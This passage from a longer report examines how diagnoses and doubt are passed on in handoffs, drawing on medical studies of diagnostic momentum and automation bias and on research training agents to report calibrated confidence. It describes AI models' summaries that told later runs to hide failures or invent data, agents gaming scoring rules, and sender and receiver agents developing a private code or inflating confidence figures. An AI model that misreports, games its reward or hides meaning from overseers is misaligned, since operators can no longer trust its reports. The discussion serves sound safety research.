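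### Corrections that reach nobody

Software can do a good job of finding the affected claims, but the new information still has to reach someone who will act on it. Hospitals have long experience with this problem. Patients often go home before all their test results are back, and a late result can overturn the diagnosis they left with.

In *Patient safety concerns arising from test results that return after hospital discharge* (2005), Roy and colleagues followed 2,644 consecutive discharges from two hospitals. According to The Hospitalist's *Test Results and Follow-Up Studies*, 41% of the patients left with results pending. Of the 2,033 pending results, 191 might have required action. The doctors surveyed were unaware of almost two-thirds of these, and 12.6% needed urgent action.

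One reason test results get missed is that they go to whoever ordered the test, who may no longer be on duty. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes reports sent to hospital doctors who won't be back for a long time, if ever. It also cites a 2009 study in which discharge summaries mentioned only 16% of the pending tests. In a case described in *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge*, a doctor ordered a urine culture for a child overnight, and the team that discharged the child didn't know about it. The culture was positive, but nobody followed it up. Several days later the child returned with a severe infection and needed intensive care.

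An agent that requests a vibration analysis at 21:30 and finishes its run at 21:45 would leave the same gap. The note's list of unfinished steps should include every check still in progress and the person or role that will receive the result. "Night operator" is a better recipient than the agent that made the request or a named employee who may have gone home.

Automatic alerts help, but they are not enough. CRICO's *The Impact of Automated Notification on Follow-up of Actionable Tests* (2018) summarises a randomised trial in which alerts sped up follow-up for patients whose doctors were in the hospital's network, but about 40% of the results that needed action still had no documented follow-up. Some doctors may have acted without recording it, but the hospital could not tell.

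Correcting results that doctors have already received is even more like the case of the faulty sensor. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process*, a review of mistakes in medical testing, cites a study in which laboratories corrected only 0.01% of reported results. Staff documented informing the responsible person in just 58% of those cases. Corrections this rare are easy to handle badly because few people get any practice at them.

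Sending every correction to every reader would make the important ones easy to miss. In Roy's study, more than nine in ten pending results needed no action, and doctors who received them all could easily have overlooked the few that needed it. A plant can use the links between records to be more selective. If the alarm limit in the pump's record turns out to be 7.1 instead of 7, the diagnosis hardly changes and a silent update is enough. If the sensor is faulty, the software should alert the operator on duty, ask her to acknowledge the correction, and call the shift supervisor if she doesn't.

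## Receiving a claim and deciding what to recheck

At 22:00 the night operator has a note with a dozen lines and must decide which to check. Accepting them all is easier, and a diagnosis tends to look more settled with each person who repeats it, even if nobody has tested it. Doctors call this *diagnostic momentum*. A bearing described as "probably worn" at 21:10 can be recorded as worn in the pump's history by morning.

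### Trials with a wrong diagnosis

Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* by deliberately giving doctors and students a wrong diagnosis. Each participant spent four or five minutes alone assessing a talking mannequin that simulated a patient having a heart attack. The patient first said that his family doctor had sent him to the emergency department. In one version the family doctor had named no diagnosis, in another he suspected a heart attack, and in a third a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The patient's other answers came from the same script every time. If asked, he described a pressing pain that spread to his left elbow and neck, which is typical of a heart attack.

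| Family doctor's diagnosis | Students who were right | Physicians who were right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% (48 of 52) | 95% (20 of 21) |
| Heart attack (correct) | 94% (49 of 52) | Not tested |
| Pulmonary embolism (wrong) | 27% (14 of 52) | 65% (15 of 23) |

After being given the wrong diagnosis, 31 students and 6 physicians repeated it as their own. The six physicians are 26% of their group, although the paper's abstract gives 19%. The scoring was generous, since participants counted as right if they mentioned a heart attack as one possibility. Nearly three-quarters of the students given the wrong diagnosis therefore never mentioned a heart attack, even though they had an extra minute.

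The figure for physicians is less certain. The researchers had planned for about 80 physicians but stopped at 44 because the difference had passed their preset limit for stopping. Trials that stop this way tend to overstate an effect, so the true drop may be smaller than 30 points.

One routine test protected most of the physicians. Of the 23 who heard the wrong diagnosis, 21 either made the right one or ordered a full electrocardiogram, which would probably have revealed the heart attack. Only 54% of the misled students did either. A plant could get similar protection by requiring a reading with the portable meter before every swap, regardless of the note about the bearing.

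A Japanese experiment published in 2024 more closely resembled a shift handoff. Forty interns listened to recordings of eight emergency department handoffs, four with a correct working diagnosis and four with an incorrect one. Their error rate was 20.6% after a correct diagnosis and 57.5% after an incorrect one. The researchers attributed 48 of the 92 errors after an incorrect diagnosis to diagnostic momentum. Those 48 errors made up 30% of all answers in the incorrect-diagnosis cases.

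Every recording came with a diagnosis, so the 37-point gap combines the harm from wrong diagnoses with the help from right ones. The cases with wrong diagnoses may also have been harder.

### Why one trial found no loss of accuracy

In Rotterdam, Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) gave medical interns six invented referral letters from family doctors (*Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question*). Two letters suggested the correct diagnosis, two suggested a wrong one and two suggested none. The averages for the interns in the analysis were:

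| Suggestion in the letter | Accuracy, from 0 to 1 | Alternatives listed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 1.85 |
| Correct | 0.57 | 1.52 |
| Wrong | 0.51 | 1.42 |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. Any suggestion, right or wrong, reduced the number of alternatives the interns considered but had no clear effect on their confidence or on how long they took.

Staal and colleagues suggest that inexperienced doctors reason more deliberately and so notice when evidence conflicts with a suggestion. That is hard to reconcile with the Basel trial by Meyer and colleagues, in which wrong suggestions misled students far more often than physicians. A likelier explanation is that the letters already contained the evidence. Readers had the symptoms in front of them even when the suggestion was wrong, whereas participants at the mannequin learned about a symptom only if they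 asked. The letters were also so hard that interns got fewer than half of them right without any suggestion, which left less room for a wrong suggestion to lower their accuracy.

The trial was also small, with 11 to 16 answers for each version of each letter, and the results vary erratically. For a patient with a painful leg, 73% of interns were right after a wrong suggestion, compared with 31% after no suggestion. It would be unwise to conclude from this trial that wrong suggestions are harmless.

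The night operator is much like the participants at the mannequin. She has no second reading until she takes one, and "pump bearing worn" gives her no reason to. The shorter list of alternatives also matters because, as Staal and colleagues point out, a doctor can switch more easily to a diagnosis already on the list when an illness takes an unexpected course. Likewise, an operator who has the sensor in mind is better prepared if its reading suddenly drops to zero.

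### Who challenges the diagnosis

Experience helps people question what they receive. *The effects of rudeness, experience, and perspective-taking on challenging premature closure* (2020) describes 41 simulations in a children's intensive care unit. "Premature closure" means settling on a diagnosis too early. Each doctor took over the care of a 14-year-old girl with leukaemia. The diagnosis in the handoff was sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but she had cardiac tamponade, in which fluid presses on the heart.

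Only 31% of the residents, the most junior doctors, challenged the diagnosis, compared with 86% of the fellows, who were training as specialists, and 82% of the senior attending doctors. The more experienced doctors also challenged it sooner.

Half the handoffs were deliberately rude. Doctors challenged the diagnosis in 55% of the rude handoffs and 71% of the neutral ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was wider among residents, who challenged it in one of eight rude handoffs and four of eight neutral ones, but these numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

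General knowledge may not protect people from accepting a wrong claim. In the Basel trial, students who resisted the wrong diagnosis had done no better on a test of medical knowledge than students who accepted it. Students who asked what the pain felt like and where it spread were more often right, but knowing that these were typical signs of a heart attack didn't make a student more likely to ask about them. The pump note shouldn't depend on the operator remembering that sensors fail, and it can include the question she needs to ask.

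### When a new person catches the mistake

A change of shift also brings in someone who did not make the original diagnosis and may look at it afresh. *Leveraging Care Transitions to Identify Diagnostic Errors in Hospital Medicine* (Olson, Gupta and colleagues) used the weekly change of doctors at a Northwestern University hospital to look for diagnostic errors. On the second day of each new week, incoming doctors reported whether the diagnosis of one or two randomly chosen patients had changed. Two reviewers then judged whether each change revealed an earlier mistake.

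The diagnosis had changed for 184 of 1,011 patients (18.2%), and in 59 cases (5.8%) the reviewers found an error. According to AJMC's *Lower Diagnostic Error Rates Found Among Hospitalized Patients During Care Transitions*, ten of these errors harmed the patient and one probably contributed to a death. Most of the changes therefore did not correct a mistake. Doctors learn more about a patient as the days pass, and a good working diagnosis can still turn out to be wrong.

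The study can't show how many of the 59 errors the outgoing doctor would have found by staying another two days. It also counted only errors that the incoming doctor caught, so it doesn't conflict with the evidence for diagnostic momentum, in which receivers sometimes repeat earlier mistakes.

The most common cause of error, accounting for half of those the reviewers listed, was missed information in the patient's electronic record. Incoming doctors could therefore correct many diagnoses without ordering anything new. Similarly, the pump's maintenance log might show that the same sensor failed twice last month.

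Evidence is stronger for having two doctors discuss a case while both are present. Freund, Rousseau and colleagues (2015) planned a randomised trial of this in *Cross-checking to reduce adverse events resulting from medical errors*, because a single doctor often handles an emergency patient from start to finish. Meyer and colleagues report that regular cross-checking between emergency doctors led to significantly fewer adverse events.

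### When the diagnosis comes from an AI system

Plants and hospitals often rely on a person to review an AI system's output, but AHRQ warns that people do not always review it well. Researchers call the tendency to accept such output too readily *automation bias*. It resembles diagnostic momentum, except that the claim comes from a machine.

People may not treat AI and human senders very differently. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice made readers less accurate whether or not it had the AI label. But the paper's own pilot tested AI agents as receivers, and their response depended on the supposed source.

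A run of good advice can make the problem worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists had an accuracy of 79.7% when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. An operator could similarly come to trust an agent that has diagnosed the plant's pumps correctly for months, and then miss its mistakes.

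Training in the use of AI doesn't solve this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included judging AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases for half the physicians. That group's first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, against 90.5% in the other group. The 76.1% includes the three cases with sound advice, so the loss on the flawed cases was probably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice.

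However, people who agree with a wrong AI diagnosis would sometimes have been wrong without the AI system too. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists saw a wrong AI label in 120 observations and gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, they had also been wrong without the AI system, and in the other 12 they had switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

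That is still a poor result. At most 39 of the 120 unaided diagnoses were right, and the wrong label turned 12 of those, at least three in ten, into errors. Across the whole trial, though, pathologists corrected 477 diagnoses with the system's help, so ignoring it would have left more errors than trusting it introduced.

Another trial shows the same overlap in errors. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors hold 260 consultations with simulated patients. The AI assistant, made by a company where one of the researchers works, raised the share of consultations in which the doctor named the right diagnosis among up to three from 62.3% to 74.6%. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the doctors' first diagnoses matched it if they could see it, and 38.8%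 matched it if the software hid it. The 17-point difference may be the effect of seeing the suggestion, but it was not statistically significant.

One possible remedy is for the system to withhold uncertain outputs. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians working alone were right in 63% of the cases that the AI system got wrong. Seeing its output lowered this to 53%, and withholding the uncertain outputs brought it back to 62%. But clinicians then missed conditions more often, perhaps because they took a missing output to mean that nothing was wrong. If the plant's software withheld every diagnosis below 0.80, the operator should still see the alarm and a line such as "cause uncertain, sensor not inspected".

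Explanations do not always protect people from bad AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Giving the receiver an easy way to check the claim may help more. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. The pump note makes verification easy by naming the instrument and where to hold it.

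### What the receiver can do

**Repeating back.** I-PASS ends with the receiver restating the handoff, a practice that Ulmer, Lutz and colleagues (2022) describe as routine in high-risk industries but underused in health care. Restating catches a misheard number or a forgotten task, but an operator can repeat "pump bearing worn" perfectly without knowing whether it is true. She should also repeat the grounds, such as "One sensor read 9, and nobody has inspected it." If she can't, she can ask the sender for them.

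**Asking for the strongest contrary evidence.** A question is useful if its answer would differ between the rival explanations. A worn bearing and a faulty sensor can both keep the alarm on, so asking "What does a second instrument read?" will help the operator more than asking "Is the alarm still on?" Asking more questions is not enough. In the Basel trial, students who accepted the wrong diagnosis asked as many questions as students who rejected it, a median of seven each.

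Staal and colleagues cite research in which deliberate reflection reduced errors of this kind. In deliberate reflection, a doctor lists several possible diagnoses and considers which findings make each one more or less likely. An operator could do a short version by asking the agent, "What is the best evidence that the bearing is sound?" If nobody has looked for any, she learns that the diagnosis hasn't been checked against contrary evidence.

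Setting a time for such questions can help. AHRQ describes a "diagnostic pause" in outpatient clinics that led clinicians to revise working diagnoses and took little extra time.

**Forming a view before reading the diagnosis.** The operator would look at the reading, the alarm limit and the sensor's history, note her own explanation, and only then open the agent's. In theory, this stops the diagnosis from steering what she notices. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), 58 students diagnosed written cases, some of which included a striking but misleading detail. When the detail came first, students read the case faster and scored 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 without it. When it came last, they scored 0.17 and did not read significantly faster. The students had been told that they should work quickly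 and that first impressions are often correct, which may have made the effect larger.

The trials that varied when the listener heard a whole diagnosis give less support. In the Japanese experiment, half the interns heard the working diagnosis at the start of the recording and half at the end. Their error rates were 39.4% and 38.8%. But nobody asked the second group to commit to their own diagnosis before hearing the sender's, so the experiment tested the order of presentation but not the full procedure.

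In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians work on written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI system's analysis first, and the other had to commit to its own answers in writing before seeing it. The first group scored 85% overall and the second 82%, compared with 75% for clinicians' answers without AI. The first group did better than the second by 8.9 points on the final diagnosis and next steps.

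This is weak evidence against forming a view first, because the AI system alone scored 87%, and being steered by advice helps when the advice is usually right. Forming a view first is meant for cases in which the advice is wrong, and this trial did not examine those separately.

People tend to hold on to their first view. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, physicians changed their initial diagnosis about half the time, but less often when they had been more confident in it. An operator who knows little about vibration could convince herself of a poor explanation and then dismiss a better one. The procedure is probably best kept for expensive decisions and for operators with relevant experience.

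An operator who gives her view first can also influence the agent's answer. In a sample of cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI system's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician answered first, compared with 3% when the AI system did. This happened even though the instructions told the model to disregard the clinician's answers. An operator who asks an agent "The bearing's gone, hasn't it?" may get her own opinion back and mistake it for an independent one, so it is safer to ask "What could explain this reading?"

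### When a check is worth its cost

The operator can't apply all of this to a dozen lines. To decide which claims justify a check, she needs to know how confident the sender is and have some idea of how much work a check would take and how much harm an error could do.

Suppose that a needless pump swap wastes $20,000 and that a decisive check, which shows for certain whether the bearing is worn, costs $1,000. Let *p* be the probability of wear. If she swaps at once, the average waste is (1 − *p*) × $20,000. If she checks first, she pays $1,000 whatever the result but never swaps needlessly. Checking is cheaper when

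(1 − p) × 20,000 > 1,000

which means whenever *p* is below 0.95. At 0.70, an immediate swap wastes $6,000 on average, so the check saves $5,000. An operator who has only "pump bearing worn" will naturally treat *p* as close to 1 and swap. Dropping the 0.70 from the note therefore changes what she ought to do on the information she has.

The exact figure matters little, since 0.60 and 0.90 both lead to a check. Even the word "probably" would have been enough to decide on one. On the scale American intelligence agencies use, only "almost certain" starts as high as 95%.

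She could also use her experience. If nine in ten such lines have proved right, she can use 0.90 and check every time. But that average might include some claims that deserved 0.99 and others that deserved 0.81. For a claim at 0.99, she would spend $1,000 to avoid an average waste of $200. She could skip those checks if each claim came with its own confidence.

The cutoff of 0.95 applies only if she would swap without checking. If a worn bearing is unlikely, she would leave the pump alone without a check, and the risk is a missed fault. If a missed fault costs $50,000, a $1,000 check pays only when *p* is above 0.02. She should therefore check when *p* is between 0.02 and 0.95.

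The portable meter may be the best place to start, even though it can only rule out a faulty sensor and can't tell wear from misalignment. If the sensor is at fault, which has a probability of 0.20, the meter reads normal and she can skip the decisive check. Otherwise the probability of wear rises to 0.875, still under 0.95, and she goes on to the decisive check. Her average cost is the meter reading plus $800 (0.80 × $1,000). This is cheaper than going straight to the decisive check if the reading costs less than $200, which it probably does, since it takes only a short walk with a handheld meter.

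**A check that can be wrong.** The microphone program from the earlier example flags 80% of worn bearings and 20% of sound ones. Suppose it costs $1,000 to run, and she swaps only if it flags the pump. She will still swap needlessly 6% of the time, at an average cost of $1,200, and leave a worn bearing running 14% of the time. If *L* is the cost of leaving it, the check pays when

1,000 + 1,200 + 0.14 × L < 6,000

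so *L* has to be below about $27,000. If a failure would cost more than that, she does better to swap at once than to trust the program's all-clear.

If a check takes time, a worn bearing can fail while she waits for the result. If the wait gives a worn bearing a 1% chance of causing $1 million in damage, it adds 0.70 × 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $7,000, to the cost of the decisive check. The total of $8,000 is more than the $6,000 the check would save, so she should swap immediately.

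The same arithmetic can put the lines of the note in order. Here the pump stands beside two other invented claims:

| Claim | Confidence | Cost of acting if it is wrong | Cost of a decisive check | Average saving from checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump bearing worn | 0.70 | $20,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Filter blocked | 0.60 | $200 | $100 | −$20 |
| Relief valve leaking | 0.90 | $150,000 | $2,000 | $13,000 |

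She should check the valve first, even though the sender was surest of that claim, and replace the filter without checking it. If the plant supplies rough costs, software could work this out before the shift starts and mark the lines worth checking. An agent that receives the note could use the same rule, but developers would first have to train it to judge how far to trust its peers.

The rule depends on the accuracy of the confidence figures. If diagnoses that an agent rates at 0.97 are right 85% of the time, an operator who acts on them without checking wastes an average of $3,000 per swap, three times the price of the check.

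## Training agents to pass on grounds and doubt

An agent that is right about only 85% of the diagnoses it rates at 0.97 may have learned this overconfidence in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software gives each attempt a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For tasks with checkable answers, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance gets the same 0 as a mistake. The model therefore does best by always guessing, and stating a confidence of 1 in the guess doesn't lower its reward.

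Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model answered 63% of them correctly, but its stated confidence was too high by 37 percentage points on average, so it was near 100% for almost every answer.

A plant could worsen an agent's tendency to leave out grounds and doubt by rewarding it whenever operators follow its recommendations. Operators are less likely to question "Pump bearing worn" than "probably worn, single sensor, not inspected".

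### A score that favours the true probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. If 0.70 is the true probability of a worn bearing given the evidence, the diagnosing agent can expect these losses:

| Reported confidence | Loss if worn | Loss if not worn | Average loss |
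|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that no report does better on average than the true probability. If *p* is the true probability and *q* the reported one, the average loss is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The agent can reduce the second term to zero by reporting *p*, but the first term, which is 0.21 for the pump, falls only if the agent gets better evidence.

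Some scoring rules that look sensible reward exaggeration. Suppose the loss were the absolute difference between the reported confidence and the outcome, rather than the squared difference. For claims that are true 70% of the time, an agent that honestly reported 0.70 would have an average loss of 0.42, while one that falsely reported certainty (1.00) would have an average loss of only 0.30.

Any such score requires someone to check whether the bearing was worn. If fitters open only the pumps that operators swap, an agent is never scored on a worn bearing it called sound. The plant would have to inspect some of the other pumps too.

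### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

An agent can cheat a reward based on the Brier score alone. It names a cause that it knows to be wrong, gives it a confidence of 0 and gets a perfect score. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that trained only for calibration have this weakness. Their own method, RLCR, combines the score with the usual reward for a right answer:

R = a − (q − a)²

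Here *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the agent reports its true probability *p*, the average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². The average reward would be 0.49 for naming the worn bearing, 0.04 for naming the faulty sensor, and 0 for naming an impossible cause. The agent therefore gets the highest average reward by naming the most likely cause and reporting its true probability.

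Damani and colleagues prove this and show that it does not hold for some other proper scoring rules. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, an answer with an even chance of being right would receive an average reward of −0.19. An answer that was sure to be wrong would receive 0, so an absurd diagnosis would get a higher reward than a doubtful one.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, after removing one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of them. They then measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group:

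| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, six other tasks | Calibration error, six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on the task it trained for, with little loss of accuracy, but about half the original error remained on unfamiliar tasks. An agent trained on pump diagnoses might well give a confidence of 0.70 to compressor diagnoses that are right only half the time.

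A low calibration error also doesn't guarantee that an agent's confidence figures are useful. An agent that gave 0.62 to every answer would have almost no calibration error here, but the operator couldn't use its figures to decide which diagnosis to check. RLCR's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.69 on the training task, where 0.5 is chance. On unfamiliar questions, its confidence in competing answers often added up to more than 1, as if an agent had given 0.70 to a worn bearing and 0.50 to a faulty sensor.

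### What followed

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) connects the squared error in the RLCR reward to an operator's decision. Suppose a receiver acts on a claim only if its confidence is at least *t*, gaining 1 − *t* if the claim is true and losing *t* if it is false. Adding up the results for every threshold from 0 to 1 gives exactly half the RLCR reward.

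The night operator's threshold for swapping the pump without a check was 0.95. Skipping the check saves $1,000 if the bearing is worn and costs her an extra $19,000 if it isn't, so she breaks even when the probability of wear is 0.95. Another operator or another pump would have a different threshold, and an agent that reports its true probability is useful to all of them. RLCR gives every threshold equal weight. A plant whose most expensive decisions depend on figures near 0.95 could give those thresholds more weight, and the agent would still earn the highest expected reward by reporting its true probability.

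Getting a model to learn from this reward can be difficult. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several attempts with Qwen3-14B. In the longest run, the model's average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. These runs were only lightly tuned, so they don't refute the results of Damani and colleagues.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to a likely cause. In this kind of training, the model learns only from the confidence values it produces. A model that nearly always writes 0.9 rarely tries 0.7, so it has little chance to learn that 0.7 would score better. The team with the stuck model had more success teaching it to state the confidence that a small program had read from its hidden states, which reduced the calibration error to 0.031.

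Other researchers have changed what the reward applies to. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues against training through stated confidence at all. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to reason about a distribution of answers, which is closest to the ranked list of causes in the pump note.

### Scoring a text by its reader

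RLCR scores one answer with one number. A handoff note contains several claims, and the operator may learn as much from "not inspected" as from 0.70. An earlier idea suits such texts better. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. They trained Llama 2 7B in two stages:

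1. The model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic. Another model merged them into one, with a confidence for each claim based on how many paragraphs contained it. If 90% named the same band, for example, the merged paragraph would express about 90% confidence. Llama then learned to write such paragraphs itself.
2. Llama wrote a new paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

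Both human and simulated readers of the resulting texts made better calibrated forecasts than readers of texts from a model trained only to be factual, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science and biomedical questions. The model also attached reasonable confidence to claims in short biographies, a task it had not been trained on.

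### A reward for handoff notes

No published experiment appears to have trained agents directly to preserve grounds and doubt in a handoff. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI reports that Chu cites. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI's models wrote summaries for their own later use, and some contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and reports that better grading lowered the rate in later runs. So training can affect the quality of notes, but OpenAI was grading for misconduct, and a note like "pump bearing worn" can be free of misconduct while omitting the grounds for the claim and how certain it is.

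The following is therefore a proposal. A developer could adapt the method of Band and colleagues to past alarms whose causes fitters later established:

1. The sender gets the full record and writes a note.
2. A receiver that sees only the note assigns probabilities to a worn bearing, a faulty sensor and other causes.
3. Software compares these probabilities with the fitters' finding and rewards the sender for the receiver's accuracy.

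With three possible causes, the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all of them. If the full pump note leads the receiver to 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and those are the true probabilities, the average loss is 0.46. The shorter note "Pump bearing worn" might lead the receiver to 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, which raises the average loss to about 0.56. The higher loss gives the sender a reason to include the doubt.

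This reward gives the sender no reason to include the grounds, because sending the three numbers alone would earn it in full. The receiver should therefore also answer questions such as "Has anyone inspected the sensor?" and "What would you conclude if a second instrument read normal?" Software can check the answer to the first question against the record, which helps a plant that has few confirmed diagnoses. The reward also needs a small penalty for length, or the sender could copy out the entire log.

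### How sender and receiver could cheat

If the same two agents train together for long enough, they may develop a private code. A full stop after "pump bearing worn" could come to mean a confidence of 0.70, and no full stop 0.95. The receiving agent's forecasts would be excellent, but an operator reading the note couldn't tell how confident the sender was.

The sender could also adapt to a receiver's bias. If the receiver subtracts 0.20 from every figure, the sender scores best by writing 0.90 when its confidence in a diagnosis is 0.70, which misleads anyone who takes the number at face value. Training with a varied set of receivers makes both tricks harder, and scoring the sender's own figure against the outcome removes the benefit of inflating it. Band and colleagues limited how far training could move the model from its starting point to keep it from exploiting quirks of the simulated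 reader.

A vague claim such as "the pump has a mechanical fault" is more likely to be true than a precise one such as "the bearing is worn". In the biographies, one version of Band and colleagues' model was more accurate than the model trained to be factual, and they attribute this to that version's less precise claims. A plant can discourage vagueness if it chooses the questions the receiver has to answer. A vague note would then leave the receiver unable to tell wear from misalignment, and the sender would lose reward.

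A receiver can also do well without reading the note. If seven in ten training cases involve worn bearings, it can give worn bearings a probability of 0.70 every time. The developer could have the receiver forecast before and after it sees the note, and reward the sender only for the improvement.

### Teaching a receiver whom to trust

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained the agent that receives claims. In their first experiments, this agent answered a question after seeing answers from two peer agents, one always right and the other always wrong. It could also see the peers' answers from five earlier rounds. The researchers rewarded it only for answering correctly.

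Qwen 2.5-3B reached 86.5% accuracy on mathematics problems when given its peers' reasoning. The researchers then swapped the peers' roles, so that the previously reliable one was wrong. Accuracy fell only to 81.1%, which suggests that the model evaluated the peers' current answers and had learned little from their past reliability. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell to 48.7%, below the 64.9% the model achieved when trained to work alone.

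Their solution separates the two judgements:

1. The agent sees only the past rounds. It describes each peer's reliability and names the most reliable one, earning a reward if it is right.
2. The agent then gets this description, the new question and the peers' current answers, but not the past rounds. It earns a reward for a correct answer.

Accuracy rose from 86.5% to 100% when the agent could see its peers' reasoning, and from 73.0% to 81.1% when it could see only their answers. Separating the stages was essential. When the researchers added the reward for naming the reliable peer to the original one-stage design, accuracy in the answers-only condition fell from 73.0% to 62.2%. The agent had learned to earn the reward by guessing the reliable peer from the current answers, without studying the past.

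Further tests used four peers and harder questions. In five of eight comparisons, a trained 4-billion-parameter model beat an untrained 30-billion-parameter model that ignored the past. Some test sets had only 40 questions, so a single answer could shift a result by 2.5 percentage points.

Past reliability is useful when the receiver can't judge the diagnosis directly, but it can also mislead. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the peers' roles again, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy with the two-stage method fell by more than 40%. They acknowledge the risk of relying too heavily on a peer that later fails. At the pump, an agent with an excellent record would deserve less trust on the night its only sensor worked loose. The receiver couldn't learn about the loose sensor from the agent's record, so the note would need to include the grounds for the diagnosis.

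The experiments also made reliability unusually easy to judge, because one peer was typically far better than the rest. At a plant, two diagnostic agents might be right 80% and 85% of the time, and each might be better on different equipment. Five past rounds would give almost no indication of which to trust.

### Training compared with prompts and software

Prompting takes fewer resources than training but does little to improve calibration. When Damani and colleagues asked the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 without this analysis and 0.03 with it, though the analysis more than doubled the length of its output.

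Prompts work better when the agent only has to remember a specific step. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, a mild reminder to check for authorisation nearly eliminated forbidden actions, even though the notes were damaged. An agent can follow that reminder by looking for an approval, but an instruction to be well calibrated gives it no information about how often its past diagnoses were wrong.

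Changing the procedure can achieve as much as training. Zhou and colleagues raised an untrained model's accuracy on programming problems from 50.0% to 75.7% by splitting the work into two stages, when the model could see only its peers' answers. Training the one-stage version reached the same accuracy. When the peers' reasoning was also visible, training did better, at 86.5% compared with 74.3%. For chains of notes, Liu found that most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and that writing each summary from the original record removed that loss.

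Software is still the best choice for fields that an agent only has to copy, but it can't check whether 0.70 was a good estimate or whether the agent overlooked misalignment. Training is most useful for those judgements.

Many plants will use another company's model and be unable to retrain it, but they can still correct its confidence figures. In the results above, a second model that estimated confidence reduced the calibration error almost as much as RLCR did. With enough past diagnoses, a simple table matching the agent's stated confidence to its past accuracy may be enough. If claims that the agent rates at 0.97 prove right 85% of the time, the note can show 0.85. This correction would need updating whenever the supplier changed the model, and it could not show which of the 0.97 claims were doubtful.

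### Will the training carry over?

A developer can't train an agent on every machine and every kind of fault. The best evidence on whether honest behaviour extends beyond the training examples comes from tests of more dramatic failures than a missing caveat. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models in fictional scenarios where a model could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

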